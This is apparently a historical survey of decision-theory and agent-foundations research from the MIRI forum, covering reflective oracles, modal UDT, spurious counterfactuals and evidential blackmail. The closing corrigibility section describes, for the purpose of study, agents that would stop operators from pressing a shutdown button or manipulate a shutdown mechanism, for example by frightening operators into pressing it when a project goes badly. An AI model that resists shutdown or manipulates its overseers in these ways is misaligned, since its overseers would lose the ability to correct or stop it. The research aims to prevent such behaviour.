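The next post was an attempt to use this oracle to build a simplicity prior, a Solomonoff-style weighting in favour of short programs. This required several tricks, including a wrapper that made any program stop, even with a faulty oracle, and a test for whether a randomly chosen program would produce an endless string of bits. If a program failed the test, the prior could not choose again, because with a faulty oracle every program might fail and the search would never end. Instead, it produced an endless string of zeros, and it marked strings from programs that passed by putting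 a 1 in front. Fallenstein called this last device a kludge.

Christiano had asked in the comments whether programs had to stop. He recalled that the results still worked if the oracle could answer arbitrarily to the extent that a program ran forever. Fallenstein dropped the requirement in *Multibit reflective oracles* (January 2015) and credited the exchange.

Suppose a program returns 1 with probability 0.5, returns 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise never stops. The new oracle treats every program as if it always finishes, and the missing 0.2 can be divided between the two outputs in any way. The oracle may therefore treat the program's probability of returning 1 as any fixed number from 0.5 to 0.7. Christiano's first comment, two months earlier, had already included this interval, so the simplification had removed it and Fallenstein later had to restore it.

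The simplicity prior became almost trivial to define. One program picks another at random, favouring short ones, and runs it. The oracle then answers questions about the combined program and supplies an output whenever the chosen program fails to produce one.

The January version also answered questions about whole strings of output, because Solomonoff induction deals with endless sequences. *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough*, another of Fallenstein's posts, removed this complication. A hypothesis now takes all the bits so far as input and returns only the next one. If the first bit is a 1 with probability 0.5, and the bit after a 1 is another 1 with probability 0.8, the string 11 has probability 0.4. Fallenstein found this while looking for the best way to get from Solomonoff induction to AIXI, where a hypothesis takes the whole history of actions and observations. A rough implementation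 of both in the programming language Haskell went up on MIRI's GitHub page. It passed the compiler's type checks but couldn't be run, because nobody had an oracle.

Another comment thread led to a theorem that derives oracles from games. Taylor noticed that finding a reflective oracle for a finite set of programs was equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium of a game with one player for each question. In this version, a program that asked the same question twice had to get the same answer. Fallenstein objected that different calls had to be independent. Otherwise, the second player in Matching Pennies could make the same call as the first player, see the answer, and win every time by doing the opposite.

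Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano solved this by adding players. Their game has *n*(2*B* + 1) players for *n* questions about programs that make at most *B* calls each. Each question has a main player, *B* copies that supply independent answers, and *B* auxiliary players whose payoffs force the copies to use the same probabilities as the main player. For the self-contradicting program, the game has three players. Algorithms for finding Nash equilibria can therefore find an oracle for any finite set of programs whose queries are only about each other and which make a limited number of calls.

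This is probably the clearest case of forum comments changing a result. Christiano's two comments determined what the oracle was about and how it treated programs that never stop. He and Taylor both became co-authors.

### Reflective Solomonoff induction and reflective AIXI

The second paper of 2015 returned to the original problem. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor first turned each hypothesis, which may run for ever, into a program that always halts. The new program queries the oracle with a threshold of ½ and tosses a coin. On heads it returns the oracle's answer. On tails it moves the threshold to ¼ or ¾, depending on the answer, and repeats the process. If the original program returns 1 with probability 0.7, the new one returns 1 with probability ½ + ⅛ + <sup>1</sup>⁄<sub>16</sub> + …, which adds up to 0.7.

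Their predictor chooses one of these programs at random and keeps it with a probability equal to the chance that the program would have produced the bits seen so far. Otherwise it chooses again. It then uses the program it kept to produce the next bit. All of this runs on a machine with a reflective oracle, so the predictor is no more powerful than the worlds it considers.

They proved that its predictions converge to the true probabilities in any world that such a machine can simulate. One of these worlds consults the predictor and always produces the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. An ordinary predictor would be wrong every time, but this one learns that each bit is a 1 with probability one half. Reflective AIXI extends the method to actions. Its hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs, and if it learns that it is in one of them, it plays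 roughly a Nash equilibrium.

A later comment on *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough* pointed out that, under this definition, the step in which the predictor keeps or rejects a program works only if a machine can compute the prior weights to any required precision. The usual weights for hypotheses in Solomonoff induction depend on the length of a program's shortest description, and a machine can only approach them from below.

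The agents also use causal decision theory, which MIRI's researchers already considered inadequate. Vladimir Slepnev, who posted as cousin_it, asked whether two such agents would both defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Fallenstein said they would, and added, "I'm not advocating this as a desirable feature." Taylor tried to build an updateless agent with the same oracles but found the result unsatisfactory, because the agent treated its decision as determining only what its exact copies would do.

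### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists had already met a version of this difficulty. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game will come close to a Nash equilibrium if each acts optimally on its beliefs and gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Such beliefs contain a "grain of truth". The problem is finding a large set of strategies for which this is possible. If each player believes that the others' strategies come from the set, its own best strategy must also be in the set, or the others will have ruled it out.

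Some small sets of strategies contain the best reply to any beliefs about their members. One example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the set of all strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. But if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply may lie outside it. A reasoner usually has to be more powerful than whatever it reasons about, and several theorems showed that certain desirable properties could not all hold at once.

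*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) used reflective oracles to build a much larger set, which contains every strategy that a machine with the oracle can carry out, including all computable strategies. Such a machine can also calculate an agent's weighted average over all these possibilities and the best strategy given that average. The agents can therefore take each other's reasoning into account while their own strategies remain in the set.

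A grain of truth is not enough for agents to reach an equilibrium if they do not know which game they are playing. In one of the paper's examples, two agents play Matching Pennies without knowing it. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. The first could win every round by always playing heads, and the second could also do better. But each started with a strong belief that if it ever departed from its routine, it would probably never get a reward again. Neither does badly enough to take that risk, so they never learn and never reach an equilibrium.

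The paper's remedy is Thompson sampling. An agent picks one hypothesis at random in proportion to its current beliefs, acts for a time as if it were true, and then picks again. The randomness makes it explore. If all the agents do this, the probability that each one's strategy is within any chosen margin of its best reply approaches 1, even if none of them knew the game at the start. The result covers only situations that come up in play, since the agents cannot learn what would have happened in other situations.

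Leike and Taylor later returned to the subject with Wyeth and Hutter in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They acknowledged that the 2016 paper had not fully correctly stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, in which the players know the game and do not use Thompson sampling, and they supplied one. They also extended reflective oracles from programs that output 0 or 1 to programs with any finite set of outputs. Finally, they showed that an agent that predicts its own future actions, and uses these predictions in place of planning, can have consistent beliefs about its own behaviour.

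A second group arrived at similar ideas from research on learning among many agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor whose hypotheses are programs that can query an oracle about the predictor itself. A reflective oracle answers queries about arbitrary programs, but this one only has to answer queries about a single predictor. The paper proves that such an oracle exists for every universal prior that a machine can approximate from below, including Solomonoff's. One of its authors said the team was influenced by Leike's work on reflective oracles and by the work of Kalai and Lehrer and two MIRI researchers, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. The team had done most of its work before the paper by Wyeth and colleagues appeared.

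### Computing an oracle and choosing one

One conclusion of Fallenstein's July 2015 talk on *Reflective variants* was "But the real world doesn't contain reflective oracles!" The proof that reflective oracles exist gave no method for building one, and it seemed possible that no finite computation could even approximate one.

Leike and colleagues showed that this was too pessimistic. Their algorithm lists all possible questions. At stage *k* it assigns a probability to each of the first *k* questions, in steps of 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, runs the relevant programs for *k* steps, and checks that no answer is already wrong. If the answers pass, it adds another question and refines the earlier values slightly. If no extension works, it goes back and tries different values. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the algorithm eventually stops revising it, and the answers converge to those of a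 reflective oracle. Nobody can tell from the output how close the answers are. Mathematicians call an oracle that can be approximated in this way limit-computable.

For the same reason, a reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle. If it could, a program could use it to calculate, in finite time and without randomness, roughly how the oracle would answer a question about that program. The program could then do the opposite, which would be a contradiction.

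The best strategies for agents in any computable game are also limit-computable. Leike and Hutter (2015) had proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that ordinary AIXI is not limit-computable, although a version that comes within a chosen margin of the best possible result is. Reflective agents have an easier task in one respect, because the oracle may pick at random between two equally good actions, so the agent never has to establish that they are equal.

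*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, a later post, describes oracles that a machine can compute outright, but that give accurate answers only about programs that finish quickly enough. The author suggested that they could probably support a reflective version of AIXItl, a computable form of AIXI that considers only programs below a certain length and running time, but worked on the theorems for only about two hours and did not attempt this. Fallenstein had already noted in 2014 that agents using finite versions would spend nearly all their computing time on the oracle, so the game would have to be far simpler than the computers playing it.

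Choosing among oracles is a harder problem. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each wants to swerve to the same side as the other. Each gets 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. If *r* and *s* are the probabilities that the first and second drivers choose right, the first driver's program returns 1 with probability *s* and the second's with probability *r*. There are three consistent solutions: both drivers always choose right, both always choose left, or each chooses at random and they collide half the time. A reflective oracle may produce any of them, and the definition gives no reason to prefer the first two.

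Slepnev raised this under the first post, asking whether bargaining problems such as dividing a sum of money would be "outsourced" to the oracle. Fallenstein agreed that they would. The later theorems do not change this, because they show that learning agents approach some equilibrium but not which one, and they assume that all the agents consult the same oracle. Two AI systems built by different companies would not share an oracle, so they would have to reach agreement some other way.

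## Updateless decision theory in provability logic

The agents built on reflective oracles followed causal decision theory, so they defected even against exact copies of themselves. The forum's members mostly studied updateless decision theory (UDT) in a separate series of posts. A UDT agent has to evaluate actions it never takes, and Slepnev had suggested a way to do this in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, posted on LessWrong in 2011. The agent in this model has a full description of the world, including its own source code, and searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take this action, I get this outcome".

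In an early post on the forum, Slepnev translated the idea into provability logic. This logic has "and", "or", "not" and "implies", plus a box operator, where □*X* means that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves *X*. LaVictoire believed that nobody had built a UDT algorithm in this logic before. Slepnev called the approach "logical causality". The equation 1 + 1 = 2 does not cause 2 + 2 = 4, but an agent can use a provable implication between two statements in place of a causal relationship.

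Let *A* stand for "the agent acts" and *O* for "the agent gets what it wants". Slepnev's simplest agent acts exactly when PA proves that acting implies getting what it wants:

*A* ↔ □(*A* → *O*)

The definition is circular, but *A* appears on the right only inside the box. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that such an equation has a solution, and that any two solutions are provably equivalent. Slepnev worked through four cases:

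- *O* is always true. Every statement implies a true one, so PA proves the implication and *A* is true.
- *O* is always false. The solution is *A* = □⊥, the statement that PA proves a contradiction. With this *A*, "*A* implies a falsehood" means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove that only if it is inconsistent, so the two sides match. PA is in fact consistent, so *A* is false.
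- *O* is the same as *A*. PA proves that *A* implies *A*, so *A* is true, and so is *O*.
- *O* is the opposite of *A*. "*A* implies not-*A*" is just a longer way to write "not-*A*", so the equation is the same as when *O* is always false, and *A* is false again. Here that makes *O* true.

The agent achieves its goal whenever that is possible. In the last case it does so by not acting, although it has no instruction that links inaction to success.

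### Modal UDT and the program that runs it

Slepnev extended the method to any finite number of actions and outcomes. Fallenstein described an equivalent algorithm, which the forum's members called modal UDT:

1. Go through the outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, go through the actions in a fixed order.
3. If PA proves that taking this action implies this outcome, take the action and stop.
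4. If the search ends without a proof, take a default action.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor runs a copy of the agent to decide whether to fill the closed box. The best conceivable outcome is $1,001,000, the contents of both boxes. The agent finds no proof that any action leads to this outcome, because if it found one, it would take that action and PA would have proved something false. The next best outcome is $1,000,000. PA proves that taking only the closed box implies this outcome, because the copy does whatever the agent does, so the agent takes only the closed box.

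Provability logic is decidable, so a program can work out what the agent would do without running the proof search. Otherwise the algorithm appears to need a halting oracle, because an ordinary program could search forever without learning that no proof exists. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) had already used the logic to design programs that read each other's source code and cooperate, but never cooperate with an opponent that defects. Two of them, Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote software that computes whether two such programs cooperate. Fallenstein and Soares added modal UDT to this software in a few lines of Haskell.

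The calculation takes polynomial time, and small cases are easy to do by hand. It uses a series of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At world 0, every statement that begins with a box is true. At each later world, □*X* is true if *X* is true at all the earlier worlds. After some point the truth value of a formula stops changing, and this final value is its value in ordinary arithmetic. For example, the equation in Slepnev's second and fourth cases is *A* ↔ □(not-*A*). *A* is true at world 0 and false at every later world, because not-*A* fails at world 0.

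### Evil problems and the optimality results

In November 2014 Fallenstein had promised a proof that UDT is optimal in a certain sense, although every decision theory fails on some fair problem. The second claim came from the LessWrong user drnickbone, who had argued for it informally. To prove either claim, Fallenstein first had to define its terms.

A decision problem is a world with a slot for an agent, and a decision theory is an agent with a slot for a world. The world may run the agent, but if the agent also ran the world, the two would call each other forever. The agent may therefore refer to the world only inside boxes, the operators that mean "it is provable that". A problem is fair if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome, and provably fair if provability logic proves this.

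Fallenstein then built an "evil" problem for each theory. Agents get the best outcome if they act differently from how that theory would act on the same problem, and the second-best outcome if they act as it would.

Suppose the target is modal UDT, with two actions and prizes of $2 and $1. Modal UDT can prove that it will get $1 whichever action it takes, because its action will always match the prediction. It therefore takes the first action on its list and gets $1. A program that always takes the second action gets $2. The problem is fair, since it amounts to a table in which the first action pays $1 and the second pays $2. Modal UDT fails because it cannot find out from PA alone which action has which prize.

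In the comments, a reader suggested that an agent could escape by choosing at random, provided the problem had no access to the randomness. The reply was that drnickbone had covered this case with a problem that offers three or more actions and rewards the one the target is least likely to take. The reader was not convinced that this counted against UDT, because the winning agent has to compute for longer than UDT, and UDT could do equally well if it were told what the winner had decided.

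In Fallenstein's optimality theorem, modal UDT gets this kind of help from an extra axiom. For every provably fair problem, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any agent if it searches for proofs in PA with φ added. The simplest φ lists which outcome each action leads to. With this list, the agent can prove that some action leads to the best available outcome, so its search stops there at the latest. The search can't stop earlier, at a better outcome, because everything the extended system proves is true. The agent would act on the proof and get that outcome, but no agent can do better than the best available one.

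The two results are compatible because of the order of their quantifiers:

- For every decision theory, there is a fair problem on which it does badly.
- For every provably fair problem, there are true axioms with which modal UDT does best.

Adding an axiom to modal UDT produces a new decision theory that can solve the evil problem aimed at the old version. The new theory has its own evil problem, which takes another axiom to solve, so no version solves all of these problems.

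The theorem seems too easy when the extra axiom simply states the answer to the problem. Christiano suggested a stronger version in the comments, and Fallenstein proved it in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* (2015). In this version, modal UDT does at least as well on a provably fair problem as any rival theory that provability logic can express, if modal UDT's axioms are enough to prove what the rival does and what it gets.

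Fallenstein and Herreshoff then found that the axioms need not mention the problem or the rival. An axiom of the form ¬□<sup>*n*</sup>⊥, with *n* boxes, suffices if *n* is large enough. With one box, it means that PA is consistent, and with two, that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. The axiom removes the first *n* of the numbered worlds. Every formula's truth value eventually stops changing, so when *n* is large enough, only the final values remain. A commenter worried that this relied on an unpublished folk theorem, but then found it in the work of the logician George Boolos.

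This makes the result much more interesting, because an agent could have such an axiom before it knows which problem it will face. But the *n* it needs depends on the problem, and for any fixed *n* there is still an evil problem.

### When the world reasons about the agent

LaVictoire showed that the theorem does not extend to problems in which the world predicts the agent by proof instead of running it. LaVictoire and Herreshoff's counterexample is a pair of worlds with the same two actions, *a* and *b*. In the first world, the outcome is good exactly when PA proves that the agent takes *a*, and in the second, exactly when PA proves that it takes *b*. An agent that always takes *a* succeeds in the first world, and an agent that always takes *b* succeeds in the second. No agent that provability logic can express succeeds in both, even if it knows which world it is in.

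The numbered worlds give a short proof. If PA proves that the agent takes *a*, then the agent takes *a* at every numbered world, including world 0. To succeed in both cases, the agent would therefore have to take *a* at world 0 when it faces one problem and *b* when it faces the other. But every boxed statement is true at world 0, and the agent can refer to the problem only inside boxes, so it takes the same action there in both cases.

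LaVictoire's pair is a more serious limit than the evil problems. Each evil problem targets a particular theory, whereas the pair is fixed in advance and every modal theory fails on at least one of the two. LaVictoire concluded that the optimality results cover only games with truly one player, since other agents would presumably reason about this one as well. LaVictoire also disliked the name "modal UDT", because the algorithm did not do what UDT was supposed to do, but thought the name was already too well established to change.

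Fallenstein and Soares had found a similar failure with their program. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the closed box only if PA proves that the agent will leave the open one. They already had a whiteboard proof of what modal UDT would do, but the program gave a different answer, and when they rechecked the proof they found a mistake. In the program's result, modal UDT takes its default action, whatever that is. PA cannot prove that the agent leaves the open box, so the closed box stays empty, and an agent whose default is to leave the open box gets nothing.

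One possible fix was to make the predictor stronger. A later post, *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, considers an "escalating" agent, which moves to a stronger proof system each time a search fails. Even PA+100, which is PA with a tower of a hundred consistency axioms, can't always predict this agent. In some worlds where PA+100 is the predictor, an agent that always takes the same action does better than the escalating agent.

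### Spurious counterfactuals and playing chicken

Proof-based agents have another difficulty, which Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, explained with a very simple choice. An agent can take $5 or $10. It finds one proof about the result of each action, compares the two amounts and takes the larger. It should take the $10, but it may take the $5 for the following reason:

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5.
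2. PA then also proves that it does not take the $10. A false premise implies anything, so PA proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing".
3. If the agent finds this proof before the proof that taking the $10 yields $10, it compares $5 with nothing and takes the $5.
4. PA can carry out this whole argument. It therefore proves that if the agent provably takes the $5, then it does take the $5.
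5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the $5, and so it does.

The statement in step 2 is a spurious counterfactual. It is true only because the agent never takes the $10. The argument depends on a known search order, because PA must prove that the agent finds the useless proof before the useful one.

Vladimir Nesov had proposed a remedy, "playing chicken with the universe". Before it considers any consequences, the agent checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action at once. PA would then have proved something false, so the rule is never triggered as long as PA is sound. Its only purpose is to prevent PA from ruling out any of the agent's actions in advance. Benson-Tilsen did not find this wholly satisfactory, because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself and might delete the rule if it could rewrite its own code.

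Modal UDT has no such rule, but its search order has the same effect. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, it would also prove that this action implied the best outcome. The agent looks for the best outcome first, so it would take either that action or another that provably leads to the best outcome. Slepnev had left it as an exercise to show that spurious proofs never interfere. A commenter pointed out that they can still exist, but only when the agent gets the best outcome anyway. Benson-Tilsen proved that, for agents with a known search order, starting with the best possible outcome for every action is the only order that guarantees the best result.

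An agent cannot start with the best outcome if there are infinitely many outcomes and none is best. Benson-Tilsen covered this case in a forum post that replaced the 2014 paper. In the post, the agent learns about the world only by checking which actions provably lead to which payoffs, and every action provably leads to some payoff. Benson-Tilsen proved that an agent that does best in all simple worlds of this kind must use the chicken rule against every action, and otherwise take the action with the highest provable payoff.

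The proof considers an agent that does not use the rule against one of its actions. PA can then prove, by Löb's theorem, that the agent does not take this action, regardless of the action's utility. The agent will therefore ignore the action even in a world where it has the highest utility.

The theorem makes the chicken rule seem less ad hoc, but its assumptions exclude the most interesting worlds, such as those containing another agent that acts on proofs. In these worlds, PA may be unable to prove what any action leads to, because it cannot prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, the other agent would find a proof of every statement.

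### When the chicken rule gives the wrong answer

Fallenstein then found a problem in which the rule itself leads the agent to the worse action. Action 2 always pays $5. Action 1 pays $10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it pays nothing. If the agent takes action 1, no such proof exists, so it gets $10. Modal UDT instead takes action 2 and gets $5.

The calculation with numbered worlds shows why:

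| World | Action modal UDT takes | Does PA prove "not action 1"? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes, since every boxed statement is true | $0 |
| 1 | 2 | No | $5 |
| 2 and later | 2 | No | $5 |

The only world in which the agent takes action 1 is world 0, where PA is inconsistent and the agent gets nothing. So PA proves that action 1 implies getting nothing. The agent has evaluated the action in a world unlike the real one. This differs from the earlier spurious counterfactuals because PA does not prove that the agent avoids action 1. Adding a consistency axiom to PA would solve this particular problem, but it is easy to construct a similar one for the stronger system.

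This mattered most for attempts to use UDT to analyse other algorithms. In *A different angle on UDT*, Soares suggested using UDT to find the best action available to any agent, whatever its algorithm. An agent can use the chicken rule to keep PA from proving what it will do, but it cannot keep PA from proving what another program will do. If the other program always takes the $5, PA proves that it never takes the $10, and therefore also proves every statement about what would happen if it did.

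Fallenstein tried to avoid this in *Third-person counterfactuals* by accepting an answer only when it is unambiguous. An action counts as leading to an outcome if that is the only outcome PA proves the action implies. If PA proves several outcomes for an action, or none, the method gives no answer. A problem is "fully informative" if PA proves exactly one outcome for each of the agent's actions, and modal UDT always takes the best action by this standard on such problems.

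This safeguard fails on the problem in the table. PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, $0 for action 1 and $5 for action 2, so the problem is fully informative. By Fallenstein's standard, modal UDT has made the best choice, and the person analysing it gets no warning that $10 was available.

The earlier optimality theorem also turned out to use a different comparison, based on what would happen if someone replaced the agent with another one. By that measure, modal UDT does worse on its own evil problem than a program that always takes the other action. But if modal UDT itself had acted differently, it would plausibly have got the second-best outcome again, because the problem would have predicted that action too. LaVictoire's digest of the forum's work on UDT, which covers posts up to 19 March 2015, presents modal UDT as fruitful to study but not a perfect version of the philosophical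 idea.

### Exploiting EDT

Not all of this work used provability logic. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Like UDT, it recommends leaving the open box in Newcomb's problem, because this is good evidence that the closed box is full. The philosopher David Lewis objected that EDT recommends managing the news instead of changing the world. In the standard example, a "smoking lesion" causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. EDT seems to advise against smoking, although abstaining would not remove the lesion.

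Fallenstein had never found this a convincing case against EDT for AI systems. An AI would know its own goals, so it would already know whether it had the taste and would learn nothing new by acting on it. *Exploiting EDT* (Fallenstein, 2014) described a better case, which Fallenstein devised with Soares.

An EDT agent invests in the stock market. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance that a scandal will force out the head of one of its companies, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher who is honest and very good at predicting AI systems finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends the agent an email that explains the scheme and asks for $100 million, but only in one of two situations:

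- There is no scandal, and the researcher predicts that the agent will pay.
- There is a scandal, and the researcher predicts that the agent will not pay.

Once the email arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal. The agent therefore expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so it pays. But paying does not affect whether there is a scandal. An agent that would pay receives the email 99.6% of the time and loses $100.2 million on average. An agent that would refuse receives it only when there is a scandal and loses $0.6 million on average. UDT compares these two policies and refuses.

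In the comments, Abram Demski noted that an EDT agent that knew about the scheme beforehand would block the researcher's emails and calls. Fallenstein agreed, and took this as a sign that EDT is unstable, since the agent wants to stop itself from following EDT later. Causal decision theory has the same defect. An agent that follows it would gladly pay for a potion that left it unable to lift more than one box, if it could drink the potion before Newcomb's predictor looked at it.

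Demski also checked whether self-knowledge could correct EDT's choice here, as it does in the smoking example. An agent that already knew it would pay would learn nothing from paying, so it would have no reason to pay. But an agent with a chicken rule cannot know in advance that it will pay, so it still treats its action as evidence and pays.

The scheme became the "evidential blackmail" problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015). A later version, XOR blackmail, replaces the scandal with termites and the $100 million with $1,000. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), the philosophers Isaacs and Levinstein make a similar point about Newcomb's problem. They agree with Lewis that EDT manages the news, but argue that Newcomb's problem does not show this, because several rival theories give the same advice there. Fallenstein's example, by contrast,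 separates EDT from UDT.

### What later work answered

Some researchers looked for a better way to separate real counterfactuals from spurious ones. An informal conjecture on the forum was that proof length might distinguish them. Fallenstein replied with the problem in the table above, where PA proves that action 1 pays nothing and does not prove that it pays $10, so the conjecture would accept the wrong answer. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* compared proof search with a method based on causal graphs. Another forum post, *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, used logical inductors, but its author expected the scheme to have spurious counterfactuals too.

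Others have proposed replacing proofs with probabilities. *Logical counterfactuals are brittle use conditionals* argues that an agent should ask what is likely given that it takes an action, partly because this makes cooperation between near-copies more robust. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* expresses doubt that uncertainty helps much, since the value of a choice should not depend on what an agent infers from having made it. Benson-Tilsen had already described the technical difficulty in 2014. If an agent knows it will not take an action, the action has probability zero, and the usual formula for conditional probability requires dividing by zero.

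*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) is the most direct continuation. It studies when an agent that follows UDT would want to rewrite itself. UDT's supporters had long expected such an agent to keep its decision procedure, but Demski, Hsia and Rapoport knew of no earlier published theorem on this. The agent compares expected utilities instead of searching for proofs, so Löb's theorem does not block it.

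A proof of a few lines shows that the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once gains nothing by rewriting itself, provided the world rewards only what the agent outwardly does. Any policy that includes rewriting itself has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without the rewriting. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because a realistic agent cannot settle every future decision in one calculation.

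The older version of UDT chooses one action at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red, and may end up with $5 instead of $10. Demski and colleagues proved that this version has no reason to rewrite itself if such failures do not occur and several other conditions hold. One condition is that each rewrite changes only one decision. Another is that the agent knows exactly how good its best future choice will be, or overestimates it, before it knows what that choice is. The researchers call this last assumption rather strong, and compare it to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found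 it.

This is progress on self-trust but not on spurious counterfactuals. The calculations make sense only if the agent does not know its own policy, and the paper assumes this instead of explaining how an agent with full access to its source code could remain uncertain about what that policy is.

A realistic agent would be uncertain because it had not finished thinking, and this creates a new problem for UDT. Under UDT, an agent does what it would have committed to at the start, but an agent that has barely begun to think may have almost arbitrary beliefs. Demski and colleagues illustrate the behaviour they want with a predictor that tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the coin may be biased and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do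 after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them. UDT gives the right answer in both cases when the uncertainty is about coins, but nobody has yet shown how to get the same behaviour when it is about mathematics.

Games between several agents are also unsolved. Slepnev had drawn up a list of open problems in UDT, and a reader questioned whether some were really open. Wei Dai replied 13 years later that at least four were still unsolved, including how agents should play when they know each other's source code and their interests only partly conflict.

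## Corrigibility, safe predictors and limited optimization

An agent will pursue the wrong goal if its programmers specified it incorrectly, whatever decision theory the agent follows. Some of the forum's members therefore looked for ways to correct such an agent, to get honest predictions from it, or to limit how hard it pursues its goal. The forum's March 2015 digest of this work lists 15 posts, three by Fallenstein and twelve by Stuart Armstrong.

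The word "corrigibility" was only a few months old when the forum opened. In May 2014 Yudkowsky asked on Facebook for a name for the idea, and Robert Miles suggested "corrigible reasoning". Yudkowsky later believed he had invented the word as well as the concept, until another researcher found the thread.

### The shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the shutdown problem a mathematical form. An agent takes an action, observes whether anyone has pressed its shutdown button, and then takes a second action. It has a normal utility function, *U*<sub>N</sub>, and a shutdown utility function, *U*<sub>S</sub>, which is highest when the agent shuts down safely. The task is to combine them into one function *U* that makes the agent do five things:

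- shut down if someone presses the button
- leave people free to press it
- avoid causing a press itself
- pass the shutdown behaviour on to any subsystem or successor it builds
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The obvious way to combine them is to use *U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and *U*<sub>S</sub> if someone does. If the agent then expects 10 units of utility from carrying on and 4 from shutting down, it would try to keep people from pressing the button to avoid losing 6 units.

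The programmers could rescale the two functions so that both options start out equal, but after a setback that reduced the value of carrying on to 7, the agent would want to shut down. *Utility indifference*, an article on LessWrong's wiki, explains that programmers could not find the right scale to begin with, because they cannot foresee the best plan a very capable agent will find under each function.

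Armstrong had proposed utility indifference in a 2010 technical report. The idea is to add a correction to the shutdown utility that makes up the difference. In the version Soares and colleagues analysed, *a* is the agent's first action and the combined function is:

- *U* = *U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button
- *U* = *U*<sub>S</sub> + E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press; *a*] if someone does.

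In the example, the correction is 10 − 4 = 6, so shutting down is now worth 4 + 6 = 10. If the chance of a press is 30%, the agent expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10. This is the same as if it disabled the button, so it has no reason to use any resources to disable it. Because the correction does not depend on the second action, the agent does whatever is best according to *U*<sub>S</sub> after a press, which is to shut down.

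### Infinite improbability drives

The correction also affects the first action. The two *U*<sub>S</sub> terms cancel on average, leaving

E[*U*; *a*] = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*].

The agent therefore ranks its first actions by how well each would turn out in the cases where nobody presses the button. Fallenstein showed how badly this can go with an agent that wants money and can play the lottery. Suppose it has two plans:

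- It can work and earn $100. The chance of a press is 10%, whatever the agent does.
- It can get a free lottery ticket that has a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million, and build a device that presses the shutdown button unless the ticket wins.

The ticket is worth $1 on average, so the agent should work. But under the second plan, the button stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press] is $1 million and the agent chooses the lottery. In 999,999 cases out of a million, the ticket loses, the device presses the button, and the agent shuts down having earned nothing.

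Yudkowsky called this an "infinite improbability drive". The agent has accurate beliefs, including about its odds of winning, but it chooses as an ordinary money-maximizer would if it were certain that nobody would press the button. The same flaw could appear without a lottery. An agent with a risky project could plan to terrify its operators into pressing the button whenever the project went badly, because the bad outcomes would then not count in its calculation.

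Armstrong pointed out that his original proposal was different. In it, the shutdown signal travels along a wire and has a tiny chance of getting lost. The agent switches to *U*<sub>S</sub> only if someone presses the button and the signal arrives. The correction gives this case the value the agent would expect under *U*<sub>N</sub> if someone pressed the button and the signal got lost.

This removes the incentive to play the lottery. If the device presses the button, the ticket has already lost, and a lost signal would not change that. The agent values this outcome at $0 and the whole plan at $1, so it works. The solution depends on the agent having no influence over the wire. If it could make the signal get lost only when the ticket won, it could build the improbability drive again. Armstrong therefore suggested using a chaotic random event that the AI could not influence.

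Fallenstein found another problem, which arises even if the wire is out of the agent's reach. The agent treats every press as if the signal will get lost, so other people can profit by betting against it. Suppose the agent has $1 million and the chance of a lost signal is one in a million. It promises to have its button pressed and offers an investor a bet in which the investor gets the agent's $1 million if the signal arrives and pays the agent $10 million if it doesn't. The agent acts as if it is sure to win the $10 million, but it will almost certainly lose its $1 million. Fallenstein also tried a variant that avoided conditioning on events with probability zero, but that variant was vulnerable to the same bet.

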